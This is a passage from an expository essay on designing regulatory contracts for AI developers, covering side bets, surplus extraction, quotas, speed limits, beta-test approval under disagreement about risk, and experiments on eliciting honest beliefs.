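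The two notions can differ even for sets of ordinary numbers. Suppose we surround every fraction between 0 and 1 with an open interval, and the lengths of the intervals add up to less than 0.01. These intervals form an open and dense set, but a number drawn at random between 0 and 1 lands in it less than 1% of the time. If we repeat this with total lengths that shrink toward zero, the numbers covered every time form a set that is topologically typical but has a total length of zero.

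Heifetz and Neeman note that arbitrarily close to any model in which beliefs determine preferences, there is one in which they do not, and vice versa. For example, if the safe developer earning 80 puts the chance of an incident at 0.1001 and the one earning 60 puts it at 0.1, the regulator can separate them with a fine of 180,000 after an incident and a reward of 20,000 otherwise. This model allows full extraction mathematically, but no regulator could use it.

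The two sides also differ on whether a mechanism keeps working when the designer's model is slightly wrong. Heifetz and Neeman conjectured that it generally does not. For example, a seller that charges exactly 2 because it believes the buyer's value is 2 sells nothing if the value is 1.99. Chen and Xiong rely on mechanisms that avoid this problem. According to Lopomo and colleagues, they argue that if a mechanism from a certain class takes all but a small part of the surplus under one model, it also does so under every model close enough to that one. In the running example, a regulator that charges 79 instead of 80 gives up 1 and can then overestimate the developer's profit by up to 1 without driving the developer away.

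Later work has mostly supported the topological result. Gizatulina and Hellwig (2017), in *The generic possibility of full surplus extraction*, extended it to very general models. *Beliefs, Payoffs, Information* finds that beliefs typically determine preferences, again in the topological sense, if people form beliefs about a rich enough set of things and derive them from their information. This suggests that the regulator could remedy the problem by adding a bet on the number of users, because a developer that expects to earn 60 probably expects fewer users than one that expects to earn 80. However, the developer can influence that number, for instance by cutting its prices.

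Neither notion of "typical" measures how likely a real industry is to meet the condition. Companies with equally safe models almost certainly differ in customers and costs, so an AI regulator should expect to leave them some rent whichever side is right.

### Sets of beliefs

Lopomo and colleagues ask how much the designer has to know. In their model, it knows only that the belief of each type t lies in some set Π(t), which is closed and convex. The strict standard they use for a developer that is unsure of its own probabilities applies equally to a regulator that is unsure what the developer thinks. Let v(t) be the profit of type t, c(t) its contract, and π·c the expected cost of contract c under belief π. *Full extraction* holds if, for any profits, some menu meets two conditions for every type t:

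- v(t) − π·c(t) ≥ 0 for every belief π in Π(t), with equality for at least one of them.
- v(t) − π·c(s) ≤ 0 for every belief π in Π(t) and every other type s.

Full extraction is still possible if no type's set of beliefs overlaps with the weighted averages of beliefs from the other types' sets. This condition is convex independence applied to sets. Full extraction fails for some profits if one type's set contains all the others and their weighted averages.

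To see how much doubt the regulator can tolerate, suppose it puts weight 1 − ε on its estimates and lets the remaining weight ε fall on any probability. Economists call this *epsilon-contamination*. The table applies it to the running example. The last column shows a safe developer's average gain from the bet if its belief is in fact 0.1.

| ε | Safe developer's belief | Risky developer's belief | Fine | Reward | Safe developer's gain |
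|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 120 | 13.3 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.095 to 0.145 | 0.38 to 0.43 | 145.5 | 24.7 | 7.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 to 0.19 | 0.36 to 0.46 | 190.6 | 44.7 | 21.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.08 to 0.28 | 0.32 to 0.52 | 720 | 280 | 180 |
| 0.25 | 0.075 to 0.325 | 0.30 to 0.55 | none works | none works | – |

The term "full extraction" is misleading here because the definition requires an honest developer to break even only under the least favourable belief in its set, and the developer may keep a great deal under the others. With ε at 0.2, the regulator charges a safe developer 80 for the licence, then pays it an average of 180 through the bet. Unless more than 82% of models are risky, the regulator would do better to skip the bet and let risky developers keep their rent of 40. With ε at 0.05, that threshold falls to about 16%.

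Overlapping ranges can also leave the designer with a single contract. Suppose the safe and risky developers both consider every probability between 0.30 and 0.325 possible. Each must weakly prefer its own contract at every belief in that interval, so the two contracts must have the same expected cost throughout it. Two contracts that each set one payment for "incident" and another for "no incident" can have equal expected costs at more than one probability only if they are identical. If the lowest-profit type considers the designer's own belief possible, the best contract is a fixed charge equal to that type's profit. Fixed fees may therefore be common partly because the people who set them are unsure what the other side believes.

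The AI regulator can do a little more with licences, because they differ in safeguards as well as in payments. The flat fees of 80 and zero still separate the developers in the running example. But no flat fees separate them in the variant where the safe model earns 20 on the strict track. Bets cannot help there either, because under a shared belief both developers expect the same difference in cost between the tracks. In that variant, the regulator fails to learn the developer's information and also loses the rent.

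Lopomo and colleagues also define a weaker kind of extraction, for which the conditions need to hold under only one belief per type. It suits a developer that sticks with the contract meant for it unless another is better under every belief it considers possible. Such a menu works far more often, but a regulator that uses it relies on developers not to switch when another contract is better under only some of those beliefs.

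When the designer knows only sets of possible beliefs, full extraction may or may not be possible, depending on how precisely the designer knows the beliefs. This settles the dispute about what is typical, because full extraction is neither typically possible nor typically impossible, whether "typical" is defined topologically or by volume.

### Learning the probabilities from samples

A regulator could try to learn the probabilities from experience. *Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling* (Fu, Haghpanah and colleagues, 2018) studies a seller that can see some samples from the true distribution of bidders' values but otherwise knows only that this distribution is on a finite list.

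Fu and colleagues show that guessing the distribution from the samples and running the best auction for that guess can go badly. In their example, two values are drawn independently and usually assigned to the two bidders at random. With a small probability ε, however, the higher value goes to bidder 1 under one candidate distribution and to bidder 2 under the other. The number of samples needed to tell the candidates apart grows in proportion to 1/ε². Yet no single auction that ignores the samples can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the best revenue under both candidates. A wrong guess may also leave bidders with an expected loss, so that they stay away.

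The solution is to make the bets depend on the samples. The seller bases each bidder's extra charge on the other bids and the samples, and sets it so that the expected charge equals the bidder's expected profit under every distribution on the list. The seller can then capture the whole surplus in one auction without learning which distribution is true. The number of samples needed is one plus the number of candidate distributions minus the dimension of the space they span. For example, five candidates that span three dimensions need three samples. If no candidate is a weighted sum of the others, one sample is enough.

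A similar idea helps in the running example. Suppose the regulator knows that a risky model's chance of an incident is 0.3 higher than a safe model's, but doesn't know either chance. It releases a comparison model, known to be safe, to a similar group of users. In addition to its fee, a developer on the light track pays 133.33 if only its own model has an incident, receives 133.33 if only the comparison model has one, and pays nothing otherwise. On average, a safe developer breaks even on these incident payments and a risky one loses 40, whether a safe model's chance of an incident is 0.1, 0.12 or 0.2.

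This protects the regulator against misjudging how often incidents happen in general, which one comparison release could not have measured. It requires a comparable model that everyone accepts as safe, which may not exist for a new kind of AI system. It also rewards the developer when the comparison model fails, so the regulator would have to keep the developer away from that trial. Fu and colleagues' guarantee does not cover distributions missing from the seller's list.

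### Contracts that work whatever the developer believes

The economist Robert Wilson wrote in 1987 that progress in game theory depends on "successive reduction in the base of common knowledge" (quoted in Heifetz and Neeman). From 2005, Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris turned this idea into a demanding standard for mechanisms, which requires that honesty be each party's best choice whatever it believes about the others.

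Under the standard, the side bet raises no more money than flat fees. A developer of either type might be certain that an incident will happen or certain that it won't, so the payments have to meet the conditions for flat fees whether or not an incident happens. The menu that raises the most money again charges 80 for the light track and nothing for the strict one, and the risky developer again keeps a rent of 40.

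This standard ignores everything the regulator does know. Zhou (2025) instead studies a designer who has a definite belief about some of the private information and judges each mechanism by its worst case over the rest. The regulator could also ask developers for their beliefs, but it would have to pay for honest answers. In *Auction Design with Private Priors and Costly Learning* (Ozbek, 2026), bidders privately know their initial estimates and their costs of learning more. The seller has to leave them rents that depend on those estimates, and may earn more by not always selling to the bidder who values the object most.

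### When the regulator does not know what the developer might learn

A developer's beliefs also change as it builds the technology. The menus for a developer that is still learning were designed for a regulator that knows how the developer's early view relates to what it will find out later. Koh and Sanguanmoo consider a regulator that does not know what the developer will learn, how quickly, or whether it can learn anything.

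In the model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful, and the developer and the regulator start with the same belief about which it is. The developer decides how far to scale the technology up and learns privately along the way. It can stop at any point but cannot undo the scaling. At any belief, it wants to scale at least as far as the regulator does. Payments can depend on the scale but not on whether the technology turns out to be harmful, because that may emerge too late or the developer may be unable to pay. This rules out a side bet on the outcome. The regulator judges each rule by its worst result across all the ways the developer might learn.

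Suppose that the two possibilities are equally likely. At scale l, a beneficial technology is worth 10l to the developer and another 10l to the rest of society. A harmful one costs the developer l² and the rest of society 4l². Without further information, the developer would stop at 5, while society would prefer 1.25. Let U(l) and V(l) be what the developer and society expect from scale l before anyone learns more. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the best guarantee comes from a fixed fee combined with a hard quota:

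**quota L\* = the scale that maximises U(l) − U(0) + V(l)**

**fee = U(L\*) − U(0)**

Here the quota is 2 and the fee is 8. If the developer learns nothing, society expects 2 from the technology and collects the fee, for a total of 10. They argue that no other rule guarantees more.

1. The developer may learn nothing. The two sides can then share at most 10, and the developer will not accept less than zero, so no rule guarantees society more than 10.
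2. Under the fee and quota, the developer always takes part. It can ignore whatever it learns, go to the quota and break even.
3. The fee does not rise with scale, so it does not distort the decision to stop. If bad news makes the developer stop early, society wants it to stop too, because the developer is the keener of the two.
4. Otherwise the developer stops at the quota, as it would have without learning. Its learning can therefore only help society, and the guarantee of 10 holds.

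The drawback is that even a developer that becomes certain of the benefits has to stop at 2. The regulator cannot safely make an exception for optimistic developers, because a developer wants to go beyond 2 whenever it thinks the technology is more than 29% likely to be beneficial, whereas society wants this only above 62%.

Without a quota, better information can make society worse off. Suppose an early test either proves the technology harmful or raises the developer's confidence that it is harmless to 90%. After the second result, the developer scales up to 45, and society's average payoff across both results is −225. If a more informative test raises confidence to 99% instead, the developer scales up to 495 and the average payoff falls to −2,475.

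No fixed tax per unit of scale guarantees society an average payoff above zero. With a tax of 3, the 99% test leads the developer to a scale of 345, and society's average payoff is −157 even after counting the revenue. A tax of 4 works under that test but fails under the kind of learning that Koh and Sanguanmoo identify as the worst. In that case, the developer learns nothing at first. If the technology is harmful, evidence of this then emerges gradually, just fast enough to keep a developer who has seen none willing to continue. If scale can reach 100, society's average payoff under a tax of 4 is about −382, and it keeps falling as the maximum scale rises. With a tax of 5, a developer with nothing to learn does not start, but if evidence of harm emerges gradually from the outset, society's average payoff is still about −134. A tax of 6 or more prevents such losses but also stops all development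 when there is nothing to learn. A tax that rises steeply enough with scale does limit the damage, and the hard quota is the extreme case of such a tax.

The worst kind of learning is plausible for technologies whose harms are rare and large, because each year without a disaster makes everyone a little more confident that the technology is safe. Liability is only a partial remedy. If the developer had to pay the extra 3l² that a harmful technology costs society at scale l, up to a ceiling of 12, its interests would match society's only up to a scale of 2. Raising the ceiling a hundredfold would raise that scale only to 20.

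Koh and Sanguanmoo also consider asking the developer for reports along the way, and find that this *dynamic screening* cannot improve the guarantee, because in the worst case the developer learns nothing and so has nothing to report. This finding covers only the worst case. A regulator might still find a menu with the same guarantee and better results when the developer does learn something.

The regulator can adjust the quota as it learns more on its own. If it became 75% confident that the technology was beneficial, and expected to learn nothing more, it would raise the quota from 2 to 6. Koh and Sanguanmoo compare their rule to regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test products within set limits. The EU's AI Act requires member states to establish such sandboxes. Koh and Sanguanmoo's result gives a regulator a reason to pay for its own evaluations, because it should adjust the limits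 based on what it finds.

### Speed limits

The fee creates a commitment problem. Once the regulator has collected the fee of 8, it would prefer to cut the quota from 2 to 1.25, where society's own payoff is highest. A developer that expects this will not pay. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, avoid the problem by leaving revenue out of the regulator's aims. They also allow for learning that comes from waiting alone, as when a side effect takes years to appear.

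The best rule is then an *adaptive speed limit*, in which the regulator sets a maximum scale at each date, charges nothing below it and forbids anything above it. The maximum is the scale the regulator would choose if it ran the technology itself with its own information. In the example, suppose benefits and harms recur in each of two years, and the regulator will learn after the first year whether the technology is harmful or beneficial. Ignoring discounting, the first year's limit falls from 1.25 to 0.625, because a harmful technology would keep doing damage at the scale it had already reached. If the technology proves beneficial, the regulator lifts the limit.

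Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this speed limit gives the best guarantee against any way the developer might learn. The result also holds for any developer that bears less of the harm than society does or captures more of the benefit. The guarantee still holds if the developer goes more slowly than the limit, because the developer is keener to proceed than society is, so anything that makes it hold back is a good reason for society to hold back too. If there are finitely many possible scales, the speed limit is also the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace later. The case for the limit is stronger if the delay gives researchers time to make the technology safer.

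The regulator sets the fee and the quota using a starting belief about whether the technology is beneficial, and assumes the developer holds the same belief. A developer that thought the technology only 25% likely to be beneficial would expect to gain at most about 2 under the quota, so it would refuse to pay the fee of 8. The rule would drive away the most cautious developers and keep the confident ones.

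## When developer and regulator start from different beliefs

A developer may be confident in its model because its tests went well, or because it reads ordinary test results more optimistically than the regulator would. Side bets were designed for developers whose confidence comes from results that the regulator hasn't seen. If both sides have seen the same results and still give different odds, the regulator learns much less from the bet.

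### What a common prior rules out

Suppose only the developer sees the safety test results. If the developer and regulator started from a common prior, and the developer could prove that it now puts the chance of an incident at 0.1, the regulator would adopt that estimate. Without a common prior, the regulator might attribute the low figure to the developer's usual optimism and keep its own estimate of 0.4.

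A theorem by Robert Aumann shows how demanding the assumption of a common prior is. As *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* summarises it, rational people with identical priors cannot disagree once their current estimates are common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows its own, and so on. The paper calls the assumption of identical priors problematic and adds that people may be unable to make their honest estimates common knowledge. A developer that gains by sounding confident is likely to have this difficulty.

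Cremer and McLean's proof uses only what each type of developer believes about the outcome, and those beliefs don't have to be accurate. The common prior lets the regulator treat a developer's belief as a summary of evidence about the model, and it also rules out bets that both sides expect to win. If the developer never accepts a bet it expects to lose, whatever its tests show, then a regulator with the same prior cannot expect to win on average.

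Theorists have a good reason to keep the assumption that both parties start from the same beliefs, because without it they could explain almost any behaviour by choosing suitable beliefs. How well it fits AI depends on whether people who share evidence about AI risk come to agree.

### Evidence of disagreement

Disagreement about AI risk can persist through long discussion. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", generalists who forecast for the project, debated threats to humanity for four months. The specialists were more worried about AI, and neither group changed the other's views much, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. Karger and colleagues write that this would be puzzling if the participants were updating like Bayesians, but less so if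 they were looking for evidence that confirmed their views. People who rated AI risk highly also overestimated how high others would rate it, so the participants' estimates were not common knowledge.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) collected forecasts about AI from 339 experts. Roughly half of the total variation came from disagreement between experts, and the rest came from each expert's own uncertainty. A regulator that asked one expert for a range of plausible values would therefore miss much of the spread.

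Most of the dispute seems to concern the future. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. Of the 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk that they compared, 82% were contradictory. The two sides disagreed mostly about forecasts and what causes what, and rarely about current facts. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy agree on the present state of the technology but not on how fast its abilities will grow or whether people could recover from failures.

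Koçak and colleagues could study only what podcast guests said in public, and those guests are not a sample of developers and regulators. But if developers and regulators differ in the same way, they could share every test result and still disagree. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern. Experts' forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable systems would do to the economy, which even a perfect test of a model's abilities would not settle. Disagreement about how fast AI would progress mattered less.

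Some disagreement arises only because people define terms differently. Partly to remove such misunderstandings, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in three rounds and showed them each other's reasons. On average, the experts gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years if nobody took additional precautions. A catastrophe could be more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or harm such as a global collapse of democracy. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to these definitions could move some risks across the 10% level they use for comparison. A contract needs a much more precise definition of the outcome than a survey does.

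Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a developer and a regulator have different information or judge the same information differently. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The company complied but said the rationale was wrong (Chen 2026, *Anthropic is complying with a government order*). A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about vulnerabilities (Lawrence 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions at the end of the month after a review (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The government may have learned something new, or the two sides may have judged the same flaws differently.

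### A sincere optimist in the running example

Suppose a developer and the regulator have seen the same evidence about the developer's risky model. The developer sincerely believes the chance of an incident is 0.1, but the regulator puts it at 0.4. The regulator offers the original side bet of 120 against 13.33.

| Light track | By the developer's estimate | By the regulator's estimate |
|---|---|---|
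| Profit before payments | 120 | 120 |
| Fee | 80 | 80 |
| Expected cost of the bet | 0 | 40 |
| Expected to remain | 40 | 0 |

The developer would keep nothing on the strict track, so it chooses the light track, where it expects to gain 40. This choice truthfully reveals the developer's belief to the regulator, but the dangerous model is still on the wrong track.

Raising the stakes deters only developers that are mildly optimistic about their risk. If the regulator multiplies both the fine and the reward by ten, a developer with a risky model avoids the light track as long as it puts the chance of an incident above 0.13. A developer that is sure the chance is 0.1 considers the bet fair at any size, so larger stakes don't deter it.

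Unfounded pessimism causes the opposite mistake. If a developer has a safe model but believes the chance that it's safe is only 0.4, it expects to lose 40 on the light track and 60 on the strict one, so it doesn't release the model.

The bet can still distinguish sincere optimism from pretence. If the stakes are slightly larger, a developer whose private estimate is 0.4 expects to lose by choosing the light track. When a company publicly dismisses a danger, a regulator could use such an offer to find out whether the company means it.

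### A model with an optimistic developer

Guerreiro and colleagues model one developer and N households over two periods, the short run and the long run. The developer is sincerely too optimistic. In each period, it chooses how many users to sell to. Users pay a price p equal to what the AI system is worth to them after allowing for harm it may do to them personally. Each additional user also causes some harm to every household, including those that do not use the system.

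Let Es be the harm that society expects one more user to cause each household, and let Ed be the harm that the developer expects. The developer is at least as optimistic as society, so Ed is never larger than Es. Guerreiro and colleagues call these beliefs dogmatic, meaning that neither side treats the other's opinion as evidence. The regulator shares society's beliefs and uses them to measure welfare. The developer may suffer the same harm as a household (χ = 1) or none at all (χ = 0).

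If the expected harm is too large for an immediate full release, the developer can first run a beta test by releasing the system to a limited number of users. A larger test is more likely to produce information. Everyone sees that information, so the developer and regulator both revise their estimates, and the developer can still withdraw the system.

A tax on realised harm is the obvious remedy. The regulator waits to see the damage and charges the developer for everything the households suffered. The developer's expected gain from one more user is then the price, minus the harm it expects to suffer itself, minus the tax it expects to pay:

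p − χEd − N × Ed = p − (N + χ)Ed

Society's expected gain from the same user is:

p − (N + χ)Es

Subtracting society's gain from the developer's leaves (N + χ)(Es − Ed). Over all users, the developer therefore overstates the value of a release by:

**gap = (N + χ)(Es − Ed) × number of users**

If the developer and regulator hold the same beliefs, the gap is zero and the developer wants what society wants. But with 100 households, a price of 10, χ = 1, Es = 0.12 and Ed = 0.03, society expects to lose 2.12 per user, while the developer expects to gain 6.97 after the tax. Across 100 users, the gap is 909.

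A regulator that knew the developer's belief could keep this developer out by setting the tax at four times the actual harm. But no multiple would deter a developer that expects no harm, because it doesn't expect to pay the tax.

### Why developers would feign pessimism

The regulator can instead charge in advance, using its own estimate of the harm. In the example, the tax is 100 × 0.12 = 12 per user, and the developer's optimism no longer reduces what it expects to pay. A difference of 0.09 remains because the developer underestimates the harm to itself, so the regulator adds χ(Es − Ed) to the tax.

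The beta test needs a larger correction. An optimistic developer expects good news and profitable sales afterwards, so it values the test more than society does. Suppose there are a million households. A test on 100,000 users always produces information, and a test on 25,000 produces it half the time. The table's units are the net loss expected from each test user, which is the same for both sides once the regulator has charged the developer for the harm. Society values the information at 100,000 units and the developer values it at 200,000.

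| Test users | Chance of information | Net value to society | Net value to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 50% | 25,000 | 75,000 |
| 100,000 | 100% | 0 | 100,000 |

Under Guerreiro and colleagues' formula for the chance that a test yields information, the developer would choose a test four times as large as the one that is best for society. By society's estimate, including the extra users would cancel the whole benefit of testing.

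A tax can correct this by charging the developer for the difference between the two valuations, which is 100,000 times the chance that the test produces information. The developer would then value each test as society does and choose 25,000 users. But to calculate the tax, the regulator has to know that the developer values the information at 200,000. If the regulator asks, the developer can claim to be as worried as society, avoid the tax and run the larger test. The developer then expects a net value of 100,000, instead of 25,000 with the tax.

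In the running example, a developer gains by claiming that its model is safe. Here it gains by sounding worried, because the regulator has its own estimate of the danger and charges more when the developer sounds optimistic.

### Testing followed by approval

The two-stage approval that Guerreiro and colleagues propose uses limits on sales instead of taxes. When the regulator expects little harm, it permits full release at once. Otherwise, it limits the first period to a beta test of the size society prefers, which is 25,000 users in the example. After seeing the results, it either permits full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system.

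The regulator doesn't need to know the developer's belief for any of this. Every developer that is at least as optimistic as society wants a test of at least 25,000 users and therefore uses the full allowance. After the test, the regulator decides using its own revised estimate. The policy therefore achieves what society would have chosen given its own beliefs. Koh and Sanguanmoo's quota, which assumes a common prior, also works because the developer is keener to proceed than society is.

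The developer is keen to release less because of optimism than because, without a tax, it counts at most its own share of the harm. In the example with 100 households, that share is one part in 101. Even a developer that expected 100 times as much harm as society does would want to release every system that society wants released. The limits would therefore also prevent harmful releases by many pessimistic developers, although a pessimist might run too small a test.

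### How far the result reaches

Guerreiro and colleagues compare their policy with linear taxes, which charge the same amount for each user. These taxes fail only in setting the size of the test, because a single tax rate cannot suit developers with different beliefs. After the test, a linear tax works well. The regulator charges nothing if the system is worth releasing and takes the whole price if it isn't.

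They also point out that a discontinuous tax can match the limits by acting as a quota. The developer pays nothing if it sells exactly the right number of licences, and at least all its revenue otherwise. In their model, the regulator cannot commit in the first period to what it will charge in the second. That rules out a side bet, in which the regulator promises payments before anyone sees the result.

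The policy is efficient only for a system that already exists. In a September 2024 version of the paper, Guerreiro and colleagues also let the developer choose how innovative to make the system, and assumed that more innovative systems are more uncertain. Testing and approval then limited the danger from the system but did not ensure that the developer chose the right level of innovation.

The policy also depends on an informative test. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is safe, while the developer thinks there is a 90% chance. With the running example's chances of an incident, six releases without an incident raise the regulator's estimate to 56%. If the only relevant event is a rare disaster, with a probability of 0.001 for a safe model and 0.004 for an unsafe one, the regulator's estimate takes about 730 releases without a disaster to reach 50%. The two sides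 could therefore disagree about such dangers for decades, and the regulator's starting belief would determine the outcome.

Since the best policy doesn't depend on the developer's belief, the regulator gains nothing by learning it. A side bet on the test result could reveal the belief, because optimists and pessimists expect different results, but the regulator would still run the same test and apply the same standard. Guerreiro and colleagues say that extracting hidden information from the developer is not the central problem in their model. They expect liability for harm to work well where developers know much more than regulators but the two sides otherwise mostly agree. They think the American reliance on liability suits that situation, while the EU's sandboxes and bans suit strong disagreement.

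### When optimism partly reflects evidence

A real developer's confidence probably comes both from tests the regulator hasn't seen and from a tendency to be hopeful. The developer's belief therefore contains some information, and the regulator has to decide how much.

In the running example, suppose half of all models are risky. Every developer with a safe model puts the chance of an incident at 0.1. Some developers with risky models sincerely put it at 0.1 too, and the rest correctly put it at 0.4. The regulator offers the menu with the side bet, and developers choose according to their beliefs. A risky model causes harm worth H on the light track and none on the strict one, and a safe model's harm is small enough to ignore.

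| Share of risky developers that believe 0.1 | Risky share of light-track models | Light track worthwhile if H is below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | Any level |
| One third | 25% | 320 |
| All | 50% | 160 |

The last column follows from the profits. Moving every developer from the light track to the strict one costs 80 per model, because a safe developer leaves the market and loses its profit of 80, while a risky one earns 40 instead of 120. The move is worthwhile if it prevents more than 80 of harm per model on average, so the light track is better when H times the risky share is below 80.

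When H is 200, a regulator that knew nothing about developers' beliefs would put every model on the strict track, for an average benefit of 20 per model. If one third of risky developers are sincere optimists, the menu raises this to 40, even though some dangerous models end up on the light track. When H is 400, these mistakes outweigh the menu's gains, and putting every model on the strict track is better. If all risky developers are optimists, every developer makes the same choice and the regulator learns nothing from the menu. Guerreiro and colleagues study a case close to this last one.

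The regulator can combine the menu with conditional approval. After developers choose, it thinks that 25% of the models on the light track are risky. An incident in a model's limited release raises the probability that the model is risky to 57%, and a release without an incident lowers it to 18%. With H at 200, the light track is worthwhile as long as this probability is below 40%, so the regulator should move a model to the strict track after an incident. But a developer that expects the regulator to move its model will pay less for the light track, so the regulator has to recalculate the fee and the bet.

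A record of earlier forecasts would also help the regulator judge how far to trust a developer's confidence. If a developer gave each of ten models a 0.1 chance of an incident and four of them had one, the developer was either very unlucky or too optimistic. Four or more incidents would occur only about 1.3% of the time if the forecasts were right, and about 62% of the time if the true chance was 0.4 per model. However, few developers have released ten comparable models, and the method works only for frequent events.

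### Bets that both sides expect to win

A regulator can also make money from a developer's optimism when the two disagree. Suppose the developer puts the chance of an incident at 0.1, the regulator puts it at 0.4, and each knows the other's view. They agree that the developer will pay 75 if an incident occurs and receive 25 if it doesn't. The developer expects to gain 0.9 × 25 − 0.1 × 75 = 15. The regulator expects to gain 0.4 × 75 − 0.6 × 25 = 15.

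Both parties expect to gain from the bet, although it only moves money from one to the other. If they multiply the stakes by 1,000, each expects to gain 15,000. Risk-neutral parties would always prefer a larger bet, so only the developer's ability to pay limits its size. Full surplus extraction also no longer caps the revenue the regulator can expect. With a fine of 12,000 and a reward of 1,333, terms the developer considers fair, the regulator could expect to take 4,000 from a developer that earns 120.

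One argument for allowing such bets is that the developer agrees to them and the public receives compensation if the regulator is right. In the running example, however, the compensation is too small. With the original bet, the regulator expects the sincere optimist on the light track to pay 80 in fees and 40 on the bet, or 120 in total. If the model does harm worth 200, the public is still 80 worse off. The regulator could raise the stakes until its expected revenue covered the harm, but the money might not go to the people harmed, and the dangerous model would remain in use.

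A regulator that profits from a developer's mistake also has a reason not to correct it. If the regulator has evidence that would persuade the developer, sharing it would move the model onto the strict track but end the profitable bet. The regulator may instead be the one that is wrong, and if the true chance is 0.1, it loses an average of 15 in public money on each bet of 75 against 25.

These objections apply more to some side bets than to others. A regulator that wants to sort developers can disclose its evidence first, then use the smallest stakes that make a false report unprofitable. Any expected profit that remains is a by-product, but a regulator that raises the stakes further is speculating against the companies it oversees.

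### Whose beliefs should measure welfare

Each side, using its own probabilities, expects to gain 15 from the bet of 75 against 25. But under any single set of probabilities, one side's expected gain equals the other's expected loss, so the bet creates nothing and the cost of arranging it is wasted. This is a reason not to count the two expected gains as a benefit to society, whoever is right about the model.

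A release is different because it can create real benefits and real harm, and the two sides disagree about the total. In the example with 100 households, a release to 100 users is worth −212 by society's beliefs and 697 by the developer's. Guerreiro and colleagues judge releases by the regulator's beliefs, following Glen Weyl's work on arbitrage and Sandroni and Squintani's on overconfidence and insurance. This assumes the optimistic developer is mistaken, so their result cannot show that the regulator is right to be cautious.

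The choice is easier to defend for harm to other people than for the developer's own losses. A company risking its own money can reasonably ask to use its own estimate of the odds, but the households in the model did not agree to that estimate, and they are no safer because the developer sincerely believes it.

Members of society also disagree with each other about the risk, which is the harder problem. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that AI would cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). The median answer was 35% from the general public, 62% from experts and 70% from superforecasters. A regulator that represents the public's beliefs would therefore worry less about such an event than one that relies on experts.

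The difference between the experts' and the public's beliefs can reverse the regulator's decision. Suppose the harm of 0.12 in the example reflects the experts' view, and the public expects less harm in proportion to its lower answer. Using the public's beliefs lowers Es to about 0.068 and raises society's expected gain per user from −2.12 to about 3.2. The regulator would then permit immediate full release, whereas under the experts' beliefs it would require a beta test. It would also have to choose whose beliefs to use when setting a side bet, because it has to decide which developers' beliefs count as optimistic.

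Experts have usually studied the question more, which is a reason to prefer their figures for technical estimates such as the chance that a safeguard fails. But they disagree about the long-run dangers, so a regulator could pick experts who support the answer it wants. It could reduce this problem by publishing, before a test begins, the probabilities behind its decision and the test results that would change them. A developer that disagreed would then know what evidence it had to produce.

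## How such contracts have worked with real people and firms

The side bet in the running example assumes that the developer works out which choice is worth most to it and then makes that choice. Real people and companies may misunderstand the payments or care about something other than the payments. Laboratory experiments can test whether people behave as assumed, because the experimenter decides what each participant knows and can tell whether a report is true.

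### Payments for honest beliefs

When experimenters pay for forecasts with a quadratic scoring rule, people's reports tend to be too close to 50%. Economists blamed risk aversion and designed rules meant to remove its effect. The binarized scoring rule, for example, rewards a more accurate report with a better chance of winning a fixed prize instead of a larger payment. Anyone who wants the best chance of winning should then report honestly, however much they dislike risk.

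Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested this rule in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, using a question with a known answer. The experimenters picked a red or a blue urn at random, told participants the chance that it was red, and asked them to report that chance. A report of q gave a participant a 1 − (1 − q)² chance of winning $8 if the urn was red and a 1 − q² chance if it was blue. The table shows three possible reports when the true chance of red is 80%.

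| Report | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (true) | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

In each version of the experiment, about 60 students played ten rounds. All were told that an accurate report gave the best chance of winning, but only some were shown the chances in numbers. Those who saw the numbers reported falsely 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for those who didn't. Another group started without the numbers and learned after each round what chance of winning their reports had given them. Its rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

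Most of the additional false reports fell between the true chance and 50%. Participants' attitudes to risk did not predict who would misreport. Some apparently wanted to hedge, and one explained that reporting 50% gave a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn came up. Others had trouble combining the two chances, since a calculator that did this lowered the rate of false reports to 32.5%, although the drop was not statistically significant across all the questions. When the experimenters dropped the question about beliefs and offered people only the pairs of chances, most still did not pick the pair with the best overall chance.

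The distortion is large enough to change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition that had found men more confident than women about their performance. The confidence gap reappeared only when participants did not see how the rule paid.

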